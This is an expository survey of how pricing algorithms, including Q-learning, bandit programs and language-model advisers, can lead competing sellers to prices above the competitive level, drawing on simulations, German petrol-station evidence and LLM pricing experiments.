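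A history of this kind for the two-seller market, with a target of 4, looks like this:

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's sales | B's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Both sellers fit the demand line 12 − 1.5p and charge 4. Each then sells 6 units, as its line predicts, so refitting changes nothing and both keep charging 4. If only A cut its price to 3.5, it would earn 24.5 instead of 24, but its line predicts only 23.6. A's data can't reveal this error because A now collects data only at 4, the one price where its line is correct.

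Two sellers can also get stuck at different prices. Prices of 4 and 4.5 can persist if k is 0.375 for the seller charging 4 and about 0.89 for the other. So the bias doesn't necessarily make their prices equal, even when the sellers face identical demand.

These constructions show which prices can last once sellers reach them. They don't settle whether sellers with an ordinary price history would end up at a high price, because the history is chosen to fit the target price.

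### How independent experiments lead to correlated prices

Baek and colleagues start their firms with independent random prices, which is a less contrived history because managers might have set such prices by hand. The firms then switch to estimate-then-optimise and make no further random changes. The theorems apply when both phases are long.

The main theorem applies when every firm's average price starts above its best reply to its rivals' averages, or when every firm's starts below it. In the two-seller market, averages of 4 and 4.5 qualify because the best replies are 3.625 and 3.5, so both sellers want to charge less. Averages of 2.5 and 3 also qualify, because both sellers want to charge more. Averages of 3 and 5 don't, because the cheaper seller wants to raise its price while the other wants to lower it. From either kind of start, all the firms' prices end up above the Nash price,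 though firms that start too low take some time to get there.

The sellers who start at 4 and 4.5 experimented independently, so k begins at about 0 and both drop to their best replies. Each seller's record now includes periods in which its own price and its rival's were both low. That makes k positive, so demand looks less sensitive to price than it is.

The correlation persists although neither seller responds directly to the other's price. It could fade if one price soon rose above its past average while the other stayed below, but the proof shows that this can't happen. Suppose A's price climbs back to its running average while B's is still below B's average. A's newest observations lie at A's average price, so they don't change the slope of A's estimated demand line. But B's average is still falling, which takes customers from A and lowers the whole line. The price that looks best to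 A falls again, so A can't be the first to cross its average. The same argument applies to B, so both prices stay on the same side of their averages.

How far prices rise depends on the start. When all firms begin with the same average and their experiments are very small, a start between the Nash and monopoly prices leaves them about where they began. A start below the Nash price, like the average of 3 in the replay test, takes them to the monopoly price. The two-seller market shows why:

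- From 4, both sellers first drop to 3.5. Moving together raises k, and once k reaches 0.5 the price that looks best is 4 again. Their average has hardly moved in the meantime, so they stay there.
- From 3, both first rise to 3.25. This also raises k, but a higher k now pushes their prices further above their average. The sellers keep moving up together, k approaches 1, and the price approaches 5.

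Sellers who start below the Nash price can therefore end up charging more than sellers who start slightly above it. With finite data, the outcome for sellers who start near the boundary depends partly on chance. In a simulated market with a Nash price of 0.667 and a monopoly price of 1, sellers started at 0.66. After 10,000 periods, about a quarter of the 2,500 runs were still near the Nash price, and the rest were close to the monopoly price.

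If two sellers with the demand used here draw their averages at random from the same range, and that range includes the Nash price, they meet the condition at least 37.5% of the time. The condition is also stricter than necessary. In simulations with ten firms whose averages lay within a common range, the average price was above Nash for 78.6% of the ranges tried. Larger initial experiments weaken the effect because they add more independent price variation to each firm's record.

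### A simulation of Boston rents

Baek and colleagues also test the mechanism in a simulated version of the Boston rental market, with 801 representative flats and 920 representative households. The households' sensitivity to price and other preferences come from an earlier study of American rentals. Each flat acts as a separate firm that fits a curve to its own rents and demand, ignoring the other flats.

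The simulation sets each landlord's costs so that the actual rents are the Nash equilibrium rents. It therefore shows what this pricing rule would do if rents were competitive to begin with, not whether Boston's rents are already too high. Monopoly rents in the model are about 25% higher than the actual rents.

Rents are random for the first 50 periods, centred anywhere from 20% below the actual level to 30% above it, and then follow the rule for 450 periods. The median rent ends above its starting benchmark across most of that range. The increase is smallest when the random rents are centred on the actual level and grows as the centre moves away from it, more steeply below than above. In runs that start 20% too low or too high, even the tenth-percentile change is positive after five rounds of repricing, and most of the increase comes within 50. For a landlord who reprices monthly, though,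 50 rounds would take more than four years.

### Why continued experiments can restore competition

Other models of sellers who ignore rivals' prices give the opposite result. In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026), sellers never stop experimenting. Each seller sets a base price for a batch of periods and charges prices that vary slightly and randomly around it. It then fits a line to the data from that batch alone and moves its base price part of the way towards the price that looks best. Prices converge to the Nash equilibrium if the sellers' experiments are independent, rivals' influence on demand is not too strong, and demand is not too curved.

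If the experiments are correlated, the formula 10/(3 − k) applies again. For experiments of equal size, k is the correlation between them, so with a correlation of 0.5 both sellers end up charging 4. Economists have long called this outcome a conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each seller acts as if its rival would match a fraction k of any price change. Light and Wang's sellers don't believe their rivals will do this, but the bias in their estimates leads them to set the same prices as if they did.

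Light and Wang give several reasons why experiments might be correlated. Amazon limits how often software can send it requests, which encourages sellers to update prices in batches at common clock times. Repricing services may update many clients together, and holidays bring simultaneous discounts. If two sellers' programs both routinely raise prices at night, their changes will be correlated. Common timing alone isn't enough, since two sellers who toss separate coins at midnight still make independent changes.

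Correlated experiments can also lower prices when sellers see only some of their rivals' prices. Suppose two small sellers see a large seller's price but not each other's. Each small seller's experiments have a correlation of 0.7 with the large seller's and 0.3 with the other small seller's. Once a small seller's regression accounts for the large seller's price, the remaining relation between the two small sellers' prices is negative, with a k of about −0.37. Each then overestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price. Light and Wang show that this effect can push prices below Nash.

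Yang, Gao and Wang study imitation in *Driven to Collusion* (2026). According to Baek and colleagues' summary, sellers who keep experimenting independently reach Nash prices, while those who also imitate each other's prices can end up above them. Copying a rival's price makes the two prices move together, which would raise k. Copying whichever seller earned most can instead make competition fiercer.

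These results differ from the theorem of Baek and colleagues because the sellers fit data with different amounts of independent price variation. In Light and Wang's model, each seller keeps its base price constant within a batch and then discards the batch. The shared drift of prices from one batch to the next therefore never enters a regression, and only the experiments determine k. The firms in Baek and colleagues' model keep their whole history and stop experimenting, so no new independent variation weakens the correlation that their early adjustments created.

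Sellers who keep their history can also return to Nash prices if they never stop experimenting. In the three-period history above, the squared deviations of A's price from its average sum to 2, and the products of A's and B's deviations sum to 1, so k is 0.5. Suppose both sellers now charge either 3.8 or 4.2 at random, independently of each other. Each round adds 0.04 to the first sum and, on average, nothing to the second. After 50 rounds, k has fallen to about 0.25, and a seller who refits its line will cut its price to about 3.71. Prices that fall together add some new correlation, but only until they settle, while continued experiments keep lowering k.

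Wu and Zeevi prove that permanent experiments lead prices to the Nash level if the experiments are large enough relative to the bias. In their simulations, prices converge even when the experiments are much smaller than the proof requires. If the experiments shrink over time instead, average prices still settle, but where they settle depends partly on chance. In simulations where both sellers' experiments shrink at the same rate, most runs end with prices above Nash. When one seller's experiments shrink much more slowly than the other's, prices cluster around Nash. Wu and Zeevi conclude that high prices are fragile, because independent sellers are unlikely to match each other's experiments so closely.

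Continuing to experiment can cost a seller little. In the two-seller market, varying the price by 0.2 costs a seller about 0.08 per period, out of a Nash profit of 22.2. A seller stuck at a price of 4 would also gain at first from learning the true slope, since it could cut its price to 3.5 and earn 24.5 instead of 24. But the gain might not last once its rival's estimates changed too, and a seller earning 24 may see no reason to experiment.

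Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers will prefer to include rivals' prices in their models anyway. In one simulated market, a seller who does so earns 3.19 per period, while a rival who doesn't earns 3.09. However, that rival never stops experimenting, so the comparison doesn't cover two sellers who have stopped and settled on a profitable mistake. How often real sellers do that depends on how much independent variation their records contain, which none of these models measures. Light and Wang cite large randomised price experiments on Alibaba and Airbnb as evidence that experimentation is spreading, but a platform's experiments are weak evidence of whether its individual sellers experiment.

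### Whether collusion requires common data

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, draw a much stronger conclusion from earlier work. They cite a paper by Li and Mehrotra and write that firms learning only from their own data naturally converge to a Nash equilibrium, "indicating that common data is necessary for collusion".

*Adaptive Learning in Uncertain and Sequential Competition* (Li and Mehrotra, 2025) presents a learning policy that uses only a seller's own data, and proves that the policy leads to a Nash equilibrium when every seller adopts it. The proof assumes that the market is stable in a particular sense and that a seller's own data are informative about its best reply to competitors. Sellers can therefore compete using only their own data if they learn from them in the right way, but the proof doesn't show that sellers who learn in other ways will also compete.

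Baek and colleagues provide a counterexample, since their firms share no data and still raise prices above the Nash level. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) provides another, in which sellers learn by trial and error from their own results. Two sellers using the same learning rule always end up colluding if the rule involves no randomness, but never collude in the long run under a broad class of randomised rules.

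The assumption about informative data is the important difference. When A is stuck at 4, its best reply is 3.5, but 4 looks best from its own record. A related paper, *LEGO* (Li, Shi and Mehrotra, 2026), also presents a policy that brings all the sellers who use it to the Nash equilibrium without sharing demand data or coordinating experiments. According to *LEGO*, the main difficulty is that sellers don't know how sensitive their sales are to their own prices, and convergence is faster if they do. If A knew that its true slope was −2, it could infer from its average price of 4 and average sales of 6 that demand was 14 − 2p, and charge 3.5 without seeing B's price.

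The sellers' records must be connected through the market, because a rival's price causes bias only if it affects sales. But prices can become high this way without sellers pooling their data, so a ban on pooling wouldn't prevent it. In Light and Wang's model, sellers who see all their rivals' prices include them in their estimates and converge to the Nash equilibrium, even if their experiments are correlated. Letting sellers see one another's prices could therefore help customers, although it might also make price cuts easier to punish.

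## Sellers who learn prices by trial and reward

The sellers in the last section fit a demand line to their records. A seller can also do without any model of demand, by keeping a score for each price it might charge. In the simplest version, its program repeats these steps:

1. Choose a price, usually the one with the highest score but occasionally a random one.
2. Record the profit.
3. Move that price's score part of the way towards the profit, and leave the other scores unchanged.

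Suppose a price of 5 has a score of 24, and the program moves a score a tenth of the way toward what the seller just earned. If the seller charges 5 and earns 15 because its rival charged less, the score drops to 23.1. Computer scientists call the program's random choices of price exploration. Without them, the program might never find a better price.

Programs of this kind are bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, because a gambler choosing between machines has the same problem. Q-learning can go further by keeping a separate score for each price in each situation, such as each pair of prices that the sellers charged last period. If a seller charges p in situation s, earns a profit π and ends up in situation s′, the new score is

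(1 − α) × old score + α × (π + δ × highest score in s′).

The learning rate α determines how far each result moves the score, and δ determines how much weight later profits get. A price cut that earns a lot today but starts a price war can therefore end up with a low score.

### Learned punishment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulate two Q-learning sellers with equal costs and similar products. Each seller chooses among 15 prices, from a little below the Nash price to a little above the monopoly price, and observes both prices from the previous period. Each seller therefore keeps a score for every price in each of 225 possible situations, or 3,375 scores in total. The sellers explore less over time. The simulations cover 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration declines, with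 1,000 sessions for each. A session ends once neither seller's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods.

The main measure is the profit gain, which is 0% at the Nash profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. Average gains range from 70% to 90% across the combinations, and the gain is 85% in the case Calvano and colleagues examine most closely. In the two-seller market used earlier, a gain of 85% would mean that each seller earns about 24.6, which would happen if both charged about 4.35.

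The sellers can earn these profits without becoming alike. Although they run the same program and have the same costs, they settle on the same price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settle on two different prices, and in the rest at least one price keeps cycling. The average gain is 86.6% when the settled prices are equal and 85.5% when they differ.

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding each other for keeping to them and punishing each other for cutting them. Calvano and colleagues looked for such punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period after the sellers had finished learning. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Even when the forced cut was the one that would bring the most immediate profit, the seller lost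 more than it gained in over 95% of cases.

In one group of sessions, both sellers had settled at 1.78, with costs of 1 and a Nash price of about 1.47. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival dropped to about 1.54, however large the cut was. After small cuts, both sellers went below the forced price before recovering. Punishment explains this better than a disturbance dying away.

The high prices mostly disappear when punishment can't work. If δ is 0.35, so that later losses count for little, the gain falls to 16%. A gain of up to about 12% can arise just because the exact Nash price isn't among the 15 available. The gain is also small when the sellers can't observe past prices. Adding competitors reduces the gain more gradually, to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

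The replay test would give a different result here. In a fixed record, the rival's next price doesn't depend on what the seller does, so undercutting never starts a price war. A program trained on such a record wouldn't learn to avoid undercutting.

### High prices without punishment

Programs that don't observe rivals' prices can't punish a price cut, but they sometimes reach high prices too. Suppose the two sellers can charge only 5 or 3. Each seller's profit is then:

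| Own price | Rival charges 5 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 |

Charging 3 earns more whatever the rival does, but a seller that sees only its own profits may not learn this. If the rival picks each price half the time, independently of the seller, charging 5 earns 20 on average and charging 3 earns 24. If the two sellers always happen to charge the same price, each earns 25 when charging 5 and 21 when charging 3, so 5 looks better.

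With these profits, 5 looks better whenever the rival matches each of the seller's prices more than three-quarters of the time. This is another form of the omitted-variable bias from the last section. *The Illusion of Collusion* uses the term "synchronicity" for how often the rival matches a given price.

Sellers can fall into step even if they explore independently. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how this happens with Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices. With the profits in the table, and little exploration, the cycle would run like this:

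1. Both sellers charge 5, and its score is near 25. Their occasional trials of 3 earn 27, so the score of 3 slowly rises.
2. One seller's score for 3 overtakes its score for 5, and it switches. The other now earns only 15 at a price of 5, so it soon switches too.
3. Both earn 21, and the score of 3 falls quickly.
4. The score of 5 barely changes, because neither seller charges 5 often enough to update it. It still mainly reflects the time when both charged 5, so both soon go back to that price.

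Neither seller learns how bad it is to charge 5 while the other charges 3, because they spend so little time in that position. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs have no way to respond to a rival's price as such, so the brief spells of low prices are not punishment, though an observer might mistake them for it.

More exploration can break the cycle. In one of the games that Banchio and Mantegazza analyse, two players earn 3.6 each if they both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. The players can keep cooperating most of the time unless they choose at random in about two-thirds of all rounds. Researchers usually set this share at a tenth or less. Their proof assumes that both players start with the same scores. Simulations without that assumption are chaotic but show similar average behaviour.

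A more reliable remedy is to update the scores of untried prices too. Suppose each program updates both scores every period, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. While both sellers charge 3, the score for 5 then falls towards 15 instead of staying near 25, and neither seller goes back to 5. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if one price is best whatever rivals do, a program that updates all its scores at the same rate will learn that price, even if its rivals use other programs.

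The remedy also works in some markets where no single price is always best. In one example, two sellers with costs of 2 choose among 100 possible prices, and all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Two such programs end up charging 2.03 or 2.13, both Nash prices on that grid. But a seller can make these updates only if it can work out what other prices would have earned. To do that, it needs to know a good deal about demand and its rival's price, or get this information from the platform.

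### How much randomness is enough

*The Illusion of Collusion* studies bandit programs that score each price by its average profit over the whole history. Two copies of a program without randomness always collude because they earn the same profits and choose the same price every period, so they never observe one seller undercutting the other. Constant exploration by both sellers rules out collusion in the long run.

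That seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose sellers also explore at a constant rate. The difference probably comes from how the programs weight old results. Suppose a seller charges one price 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If each result moves a price's score a tenth of the way toward that result, the rare price's score adjusts about 19 times more slowly per period. If the score is instead a plain average of past results, each new result moves the rare price's score further because that price has fewer results. After 1,000 periods, the rare price has about 50 results and the common one about 950, so each new result counts about 19 times as much for the rare price, which almost exactly offsets its rarity. Plain averages therefore come close to the equal updating rates that prevent coupling.

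Programs whose exploration fades out fall between these cases. If each seller tests prices at random for a while and then commits to the one with the higher average reward, the chance of collusion falls exponentially as the test gets longer. With a test of one period, the chance is one in four.

When exploration fades gradually, the outcome depends more on the payoffs. *The Illusion of Collusion* gives a rough rule for slow fading. Collusion is likely if the sellers' profit when both charge the low price is less than a quarter of their profit when both charge the high price. The rule measures profits relative to what a seller earns when its rival undercuts it. In the table above, these profits are 6 and 10, so the rule predicts that the sellers will compete.

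Small differences between the sellers don't reliably prevent collusion. In one set of simulations, two sellers using UCB with different exploration settings still collude in 41.3% of 73,000 runs. When one seller starts up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 runs end in collusion. These percentages depend on how the simulations draw the payoffs, so they don't estimate how often sellers in real markets would collude.

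### Programs that reach the Nash price

Some bandit programs provably compete. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, study programs they call mean-based. Such a program compares the average profit each price would have earned over all past periods. If one price is clearly worse than another, the chance that the program chooses it shrinks towards zero.

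The averages include periods in which the seller charged a different price, which distinguishes these programs from the ones that become alike. A program called Exp3 can estimate these averages from its own profits alone, because it gives more weight to results from prices it rarely chooses. If it had a one-in-twenty chance of charging a price and did so, it counts the profit twenty times. On average, this makes up for the periods in which it charged a different price.

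Bichler and colleagues prove that when all the sellers use mean-based programs, they eventually stop charging prices that could not be a best reply to anything their rivals might reasonably charge. The two-seller market shows why this leads to competition. If a rival's price can be anything from 0 to 10, the best reply lies between 2.5 and 5. If both sellers stay in that range, the best reply lies between 3.125 and 3.75. Another step narrows the range to 3.28 to 3.44, and further steps close in on the Nash price of 3.33.

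The theorem covers three standard types of demand in markets where sellers have equal costs and choose from a list of prices. The sellers end up at Nash prices, or at prices very near them on the list, even if they enter the market at different times. The theorem gives no upper limit on how long this takes. Bichler and colleagues describe the known mean-based versions of Exp3 as too slow for practical use and run most of their experiments with a faster version that the theorem doesn't cover.

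Those experiments pair four kinds of program in five two-seller markets, with 21 prices and 250,000 periods per run. The programs are UCB, the faster Exp3, one with constant exploration, and Thompson sampling, which chooses each price with roughly the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. Prices stay well above Nash only when both sellers use UCB, and even then the results vary a lot between runs. Pairing UCB with the constant-exploration program produces prices slightly above Nash, while the other pairs stay close to it. The effect of UCB is much weaker with more than three sellers.

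### Objections about time and identical programs

Calvano and colleagues' sellers learn slowly. In the middle of the range of settings, they take 850,000 periods on average to finish learning. That is about 1.6 years if prices change every minute, and 97 years if they change every hour. A seller updates only one of its 3,375 scores each period. Each seller's random prices also disrupt the other's learning, because they keep changing what the other should do.

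Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give reasons not to dismiss the result. Profits start to rise long before learning finishes. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, although much of what such programs learn about coordination doesn't carry over to an unfamiliar rival. Programs that estimate a smooth relation between prices and profits, for example with neural networks, could use each result to learn about many similar prices at once. The simulations with score tables don't show whether these programs would also learn to punish.

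In most of these simulations, both sellers also use the same program with the same settings. Firms that choose their software independently may be more like the mixed pairs in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, which nearly always compete. But those experiments use bandits that can't punish, so they provide little evidence about mixed pairs of programs that can. Assuming the same program is also more realistic for a market where several sellers buy their software from the same company.

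Bichler and colleagues cite other doubts about Q-learning itself. One study finds that enough exploration removes the high prices. Another, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, finds no immediate reason to think that Q-learning would easily lead to collusion.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) find in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

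No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the study infers this from their prices. Two of its authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a shorter article with the same main title. For each station, the researchers looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four things:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
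- how strongly its prices responded to crude oil shocks
- how strongly they responded to local weather

The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017. The method will miss stations where the software didn't change pricing much, and it may include some that changed their pricing for other reasons.

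Adopters may also have differed from other stations in ways that affected their margins. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may have helped to pay for it. This approach works only if brands that promoted the software weren't also changing something else that raised margins.

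Clark and Ershov put the average increase in margins at about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, they report an increase of almost 40% where all the stations adopted, compared with markets where none did. The Marketing Science Institute (MSI 2024) gives 30% for the same comparison in its description of a talk by Ershov, so the exact size is uncertain, though both figures are large.

The increase came after a delay. According to econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020), a blog post about an early draft of the study, the researchers suspected that the programs needed about a year to learn to collude. A delay fits learning better than a fixed rule that works from the first day, though station owners may also have taken time to trust the software. The programs would have had to learn much faster than Calvano and colleagues' sellers, since even a price change every five minutes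 adds up to only about 105,000 a year. That is possible because commercial programs start by training on historical data, as Clark and Ershov note.

Where every station adopted, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to respond to price increases. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment strategies in economic theory. I would not put much weight on the quicker response, because response speed was one of the signs used to identify adopters. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative, but a simple rule that matches every price cut would produce it too.

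The study also can't show whether competing stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) writes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If neighbouring stations both used it, their margins could have risen because the programs learned to punish price cuts, because similar programs began changing prices together, or because the company's software pooled information from its clients. The margins alone don't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the stations' prices became more alike.

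To narrow down the cause of high prices, an investigator could run two copies of the software in a simulated market, force one to cut its price and watch how the other responds, as Calvano and colleagues did. If prices stayed high even when neither copy could observe the other's price, punishment for price cuts could not be the explanation.

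## Rival sellers who take advice from the same language model

Some sellers ask a language model what to charge instead of training a pricing program, and their rivals may be asking the same model. Cao and Hu note, for example, that Alibaba has deployed a language model to recommend prices to sellers on Xianyu, its marketplace for second-hand goods.

Two sellers who use the same model may get similar prices from it before they have any results. They may also become more alike later if the model's provider retrains it on results from both. An investigator can rule out this second cause by using the same version of the model throughout.

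Sellers who share a language model can start out charging identical prices, though they don't always. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) let language models set prices between 0 and 5 for four competing sellers with costs of 1. In the first period, when the agents had no results to go on, every Gemini agent charged 3.00 and every Claude agent charged 2.50, in all 220 trials of each model. DeepSeek agents averaged 2.74 and GPT agents 1.87, but copies of these two models often chose different prices.

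### A model of advice and retraining

Cao and Hu study how similarity could grow through the provider's retraining. In their model, two sellers follow the advice of one language model, which tells each of them to charge a high or a low price. A seller's profit depends on a number r between 1 and 2:

| Own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2r | r |
| Low | 2 + r | 2 |

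If r is 1.5, each seller earns 3 when both charge the high price and 2 when both charge the low price. When their prices differ, the high-price seller earns 1.5 and the low-price seller earns 3.5. Each seller therefore earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does, although both would earn more if both charged the high price than if both charged the low one.

Two numbers describe the advice. In each period the language model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which applies to both sellers. The propensity θ is the probability of the high-price mode. The output fidelity ρ, between 0.5 and 1, is the probability that the advice to a seller matches the mode. Mismatches occur independently for the two sellers, so the probabilities in each period are:

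- both charge high: θρ² + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)²
- the first charges high and the second low: ρ(1 − ρ), and the same the other way round
- both charge low: θ(1 − ρ)² + (1 − θ)ρ²

After every b periods, the provider retrains the model. It first estimates how much more sellers earned after high advice than after low advice. Let h be the probability that a seller gets high advice, which is θρ + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ). A profit π counts as +π/h if it followed high advice and as −π/(1 − h) if it followed low advice. The average of these values over both sellers and all b periods is the estimate D. The provider then changes the propensity by the rule

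new log(θ/(1 − θ)) = old log(θ/(1 − θ)) + γD,

where γ is a step size that shrinks with each retraining. Working with log-odds keeps θ between 0 and 1, and makes its changes smaller near either end.

For example, if r is 1.5, ρ is 0.9 and θ is 0.5, sellers earn 2.73 on average after high advice and 2.27 after low advice. With plenty of data, D is 0.46, and a step size of 1 raises θ from 0.5 to 0.61.

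### When retraining favours high prices

Dividing by h corrects for how often the model gives each kind of advice, but the estimate doesn't correct for the rival's price, so it again has omitted-variable bias. When r is 1.5, a seller loses 0.5 by charging high and gains 1.5 if its rival charges high. High advice therefore looks better whenever it raises the probability that the rival charges high by more than 1/3 (0.5 divided by 1.5). For other values of r, the increase must exceed (2 − r)/r.

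The difference is largest when θ is one half, where it equals (2ρ − 1)². Setting this equal to (2 − r)/r gives the critical fidelity:

ρc = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

For r = 1.5, this is about 0.79. At any lower fidelity, the low price always looks better and θ falls towards 0. At a higher fidelity, the high price looks better for values of θ between two boundaries:

θ₋ and θ₊ = ½ ∓ ½√(1 − s), where s = 2(2 − r)ρ(1 − ρ) / ((r − 1)(2ρ − 1)²)

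With large batches, a propensity that starts below θ₋ falls towards 0, and one that starts above θ₋ ends at θ₊. For r = 1.5:

| Fidelity ρ | Starting points that lead to low prices | Where θ settles from higher starting points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | all | – |
| 0.8 | below 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | below 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | none above 0 | 1 |

A small increase in fidelity can have a large effect. If θ starts at one half, it falls to 0 when ρ is 0.78 but rises to 0.67 when ρ is 0.8.

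To see why θ stops at 0.92 when ρ is 0.9, compare what sellers earn at three propensities:

| θ | Rival charges high after high advice | Rival charges high after low advice | Average profit after high advice | Average profit after low advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 10% | 2.04 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 18% | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 83% | 2.85 | 3.25 |

When θ is near 0, the model is almost always in the low-price mode. A seller advised to charge a high price has probably received a stray recommendation, so its rival is probably charging a low price and taking its customers. High prices then look bad, and retraining makes them rarer. When θ is near 1, advice to charge a low price is the stray recommendation. A seller who gets it usually undercuts a rival who is charging a high price, which is very profitable, so retraining makes low-price advice a little more common. Between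 these extremes, a seller's advice is a better guide to its rival's price, and high prices look best because when one seller charges a high price, the other usually does too.

At θ = 0.92, both sellers charge the high price in about 75% of periods, their prices differ in 18%, and both charge the low price in 7%. Cao and Hu argue that the occasional low prices would make this pattern harder for competition authorities to detect.

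### Why large batches make the outcome more predictable

Small batches can push θ across the boundary by chance. Cao and Hu simulate the case r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.85, where the boundary is at 0.15 and the high-price outcome at 0.85. All runs start at 0.5, and there are 20 for each batch size:

| Periods between retrainings | Runs that end at the high-price outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 70% |
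| 16 | 95% |
| 64 | 100% |

With a batch of one period, the first retraining has a large effect. If both sellers get low advice, each earns 2. The provider divides this by one half, which makes D −4 and lowers θ from 0.5 to 0.02. If the sellers get different advice, θ drops to 0.12. One of these two outcomes occurs in about 63% of runs and leaves θ below the boundary after a single period, though θ can still rise back above it. A batch of 64 periods averages out this chance variation. The 15% also reflects the large first step in the simulation, so it isn't a general estimate for frequent retraining.

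Larger batches make high prices more likely if θ starts above the boundary and low prices more likely if it starts below. The range of starting points from which both outcomes are reasonably likely shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size roughly halves it. When fidelity is well above the threshold, the boundary is close to 0, so most starting points lead to high prices.

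Cao and Hu expect real models to start above the boundary, because business texts in their training data describe how profitable coordinated pricing can be. They also cite an experiment in which language models cooperated about 98% of the time when a game was presented as a real business situation, but 37% when the same rules described an imaginary world. These figures suggest that models often cooperate in business settings, but they don't measure θ for any real pricing model. Cao and Hu add that providers release major updates only every 6 to 12 months, so batches would be very large if providers trained on sellers' results at all.

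### Whether the assumptions hold

The shared mode is hard to match to a real language model because the model computes each answer separately. Suppose two sellers send the same question to the same version. If the model chooses randomly among likely answers, the sellers' prices vary independently, and the low price earns more on average. If the model always gives its most likely answer, both sellers get the same price, but that price never varies, so the provider can't compare high advice with low. Cao and Hu's mechanism needs advice that changes over time for both sellers together. Something that appears in both sellers' questions, such as a holiday or a change in costs, might cause such changes.

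Sellers must also follow the advice. Cao and Hu cite research finding that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to human judgement, and they treat occasional overrides as lower fidelity. If each seller ignored the advice in three periods out of ten and tossed a coin instead, a fidelity of 0.9 would in effect fall to 0.78, just below the threshold. Real overrides are unlikely to be random, though. A seller who overrides only advice to price high, to undercut rivals, would lower prices in a way that a change in ρ doesn't capture. *How language model agents reshape price competition* describes vendors' designs in which an agent prepares a price change and an operator approves it, so human review is a realistic possibility.

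The provider must also see what the sellers earned. A seller who wants good advice has a reason to report it, and the experiments described below put past prices, sales and profits into every prompt. A provider that stored such prompts from competing sellers would have the shared record that Cao and Hu assume. Its terms of service determine whether it may train on them.

By default, the terms of two large providers rule out training on business customers' content. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on what these customers submit or on the answers they receive. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same clause in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's current agreement for businesses and developers took effect in January 2026 and covers API access as well as business subscriptions. In the clause that ConductAtlas quotes, OpenAI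 agrees not to use customers' content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly consents. OpenAI's earlier business terms (2023) had no exception for customers who consent.

The rules for individual accounts are looser. OpenAI may use content from these accounts to develop and improve its services, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic lets individual users opt out of training, but ConductAtlas quotes exceptions for users' feedback and material flagged for safety review. A shopkeeper who asks for pricing advice through a personal account could therefore contribute training data to a later version of the model.

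Cao and Hu base their account of data sharing largely on default settings. They point out that Google's Gemini keeps and uses adults' conversations by default, and that Anthropic made sharing the default in August 2025. Their example closest to business use is an xAI programme that gives developers $150 a month in credits for sharing their data and doesn't let them leave after joining. But they overstate the case when they infer from these defaults that providers routinely collect the results of competing businesses. Companies that sell pricing software and pool their clients' sales data are closer to the provider in the model.

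Even a provider with the data would have to train the model to raise sellers' profits. General-purpose models usually learn first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Cao and Hu suggest that the provider could infer success from whether sellers keep following the advice. That could work if sellers judge advice by their profits, but they may also keep following it because it sounds sensible or wins customers. Cao and Hu's model shows how a provider could cause high prices without intending to, but they offer no evidence that any provider has done so.

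### High prices without retraining

The best-known experiments with language-model sellers involve no retraining. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing sellers its own agent based on GPT-4. They used the same market as Calvano and colleagues, with costs of 1, a Nash price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92.

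In each of 300 periods, an agent's prompt contained both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 periods, the agent's own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't include the demand formula, mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a program. OpenAI did not train on the agents' queries, so the model stayed the same while the history in its prompt changed.

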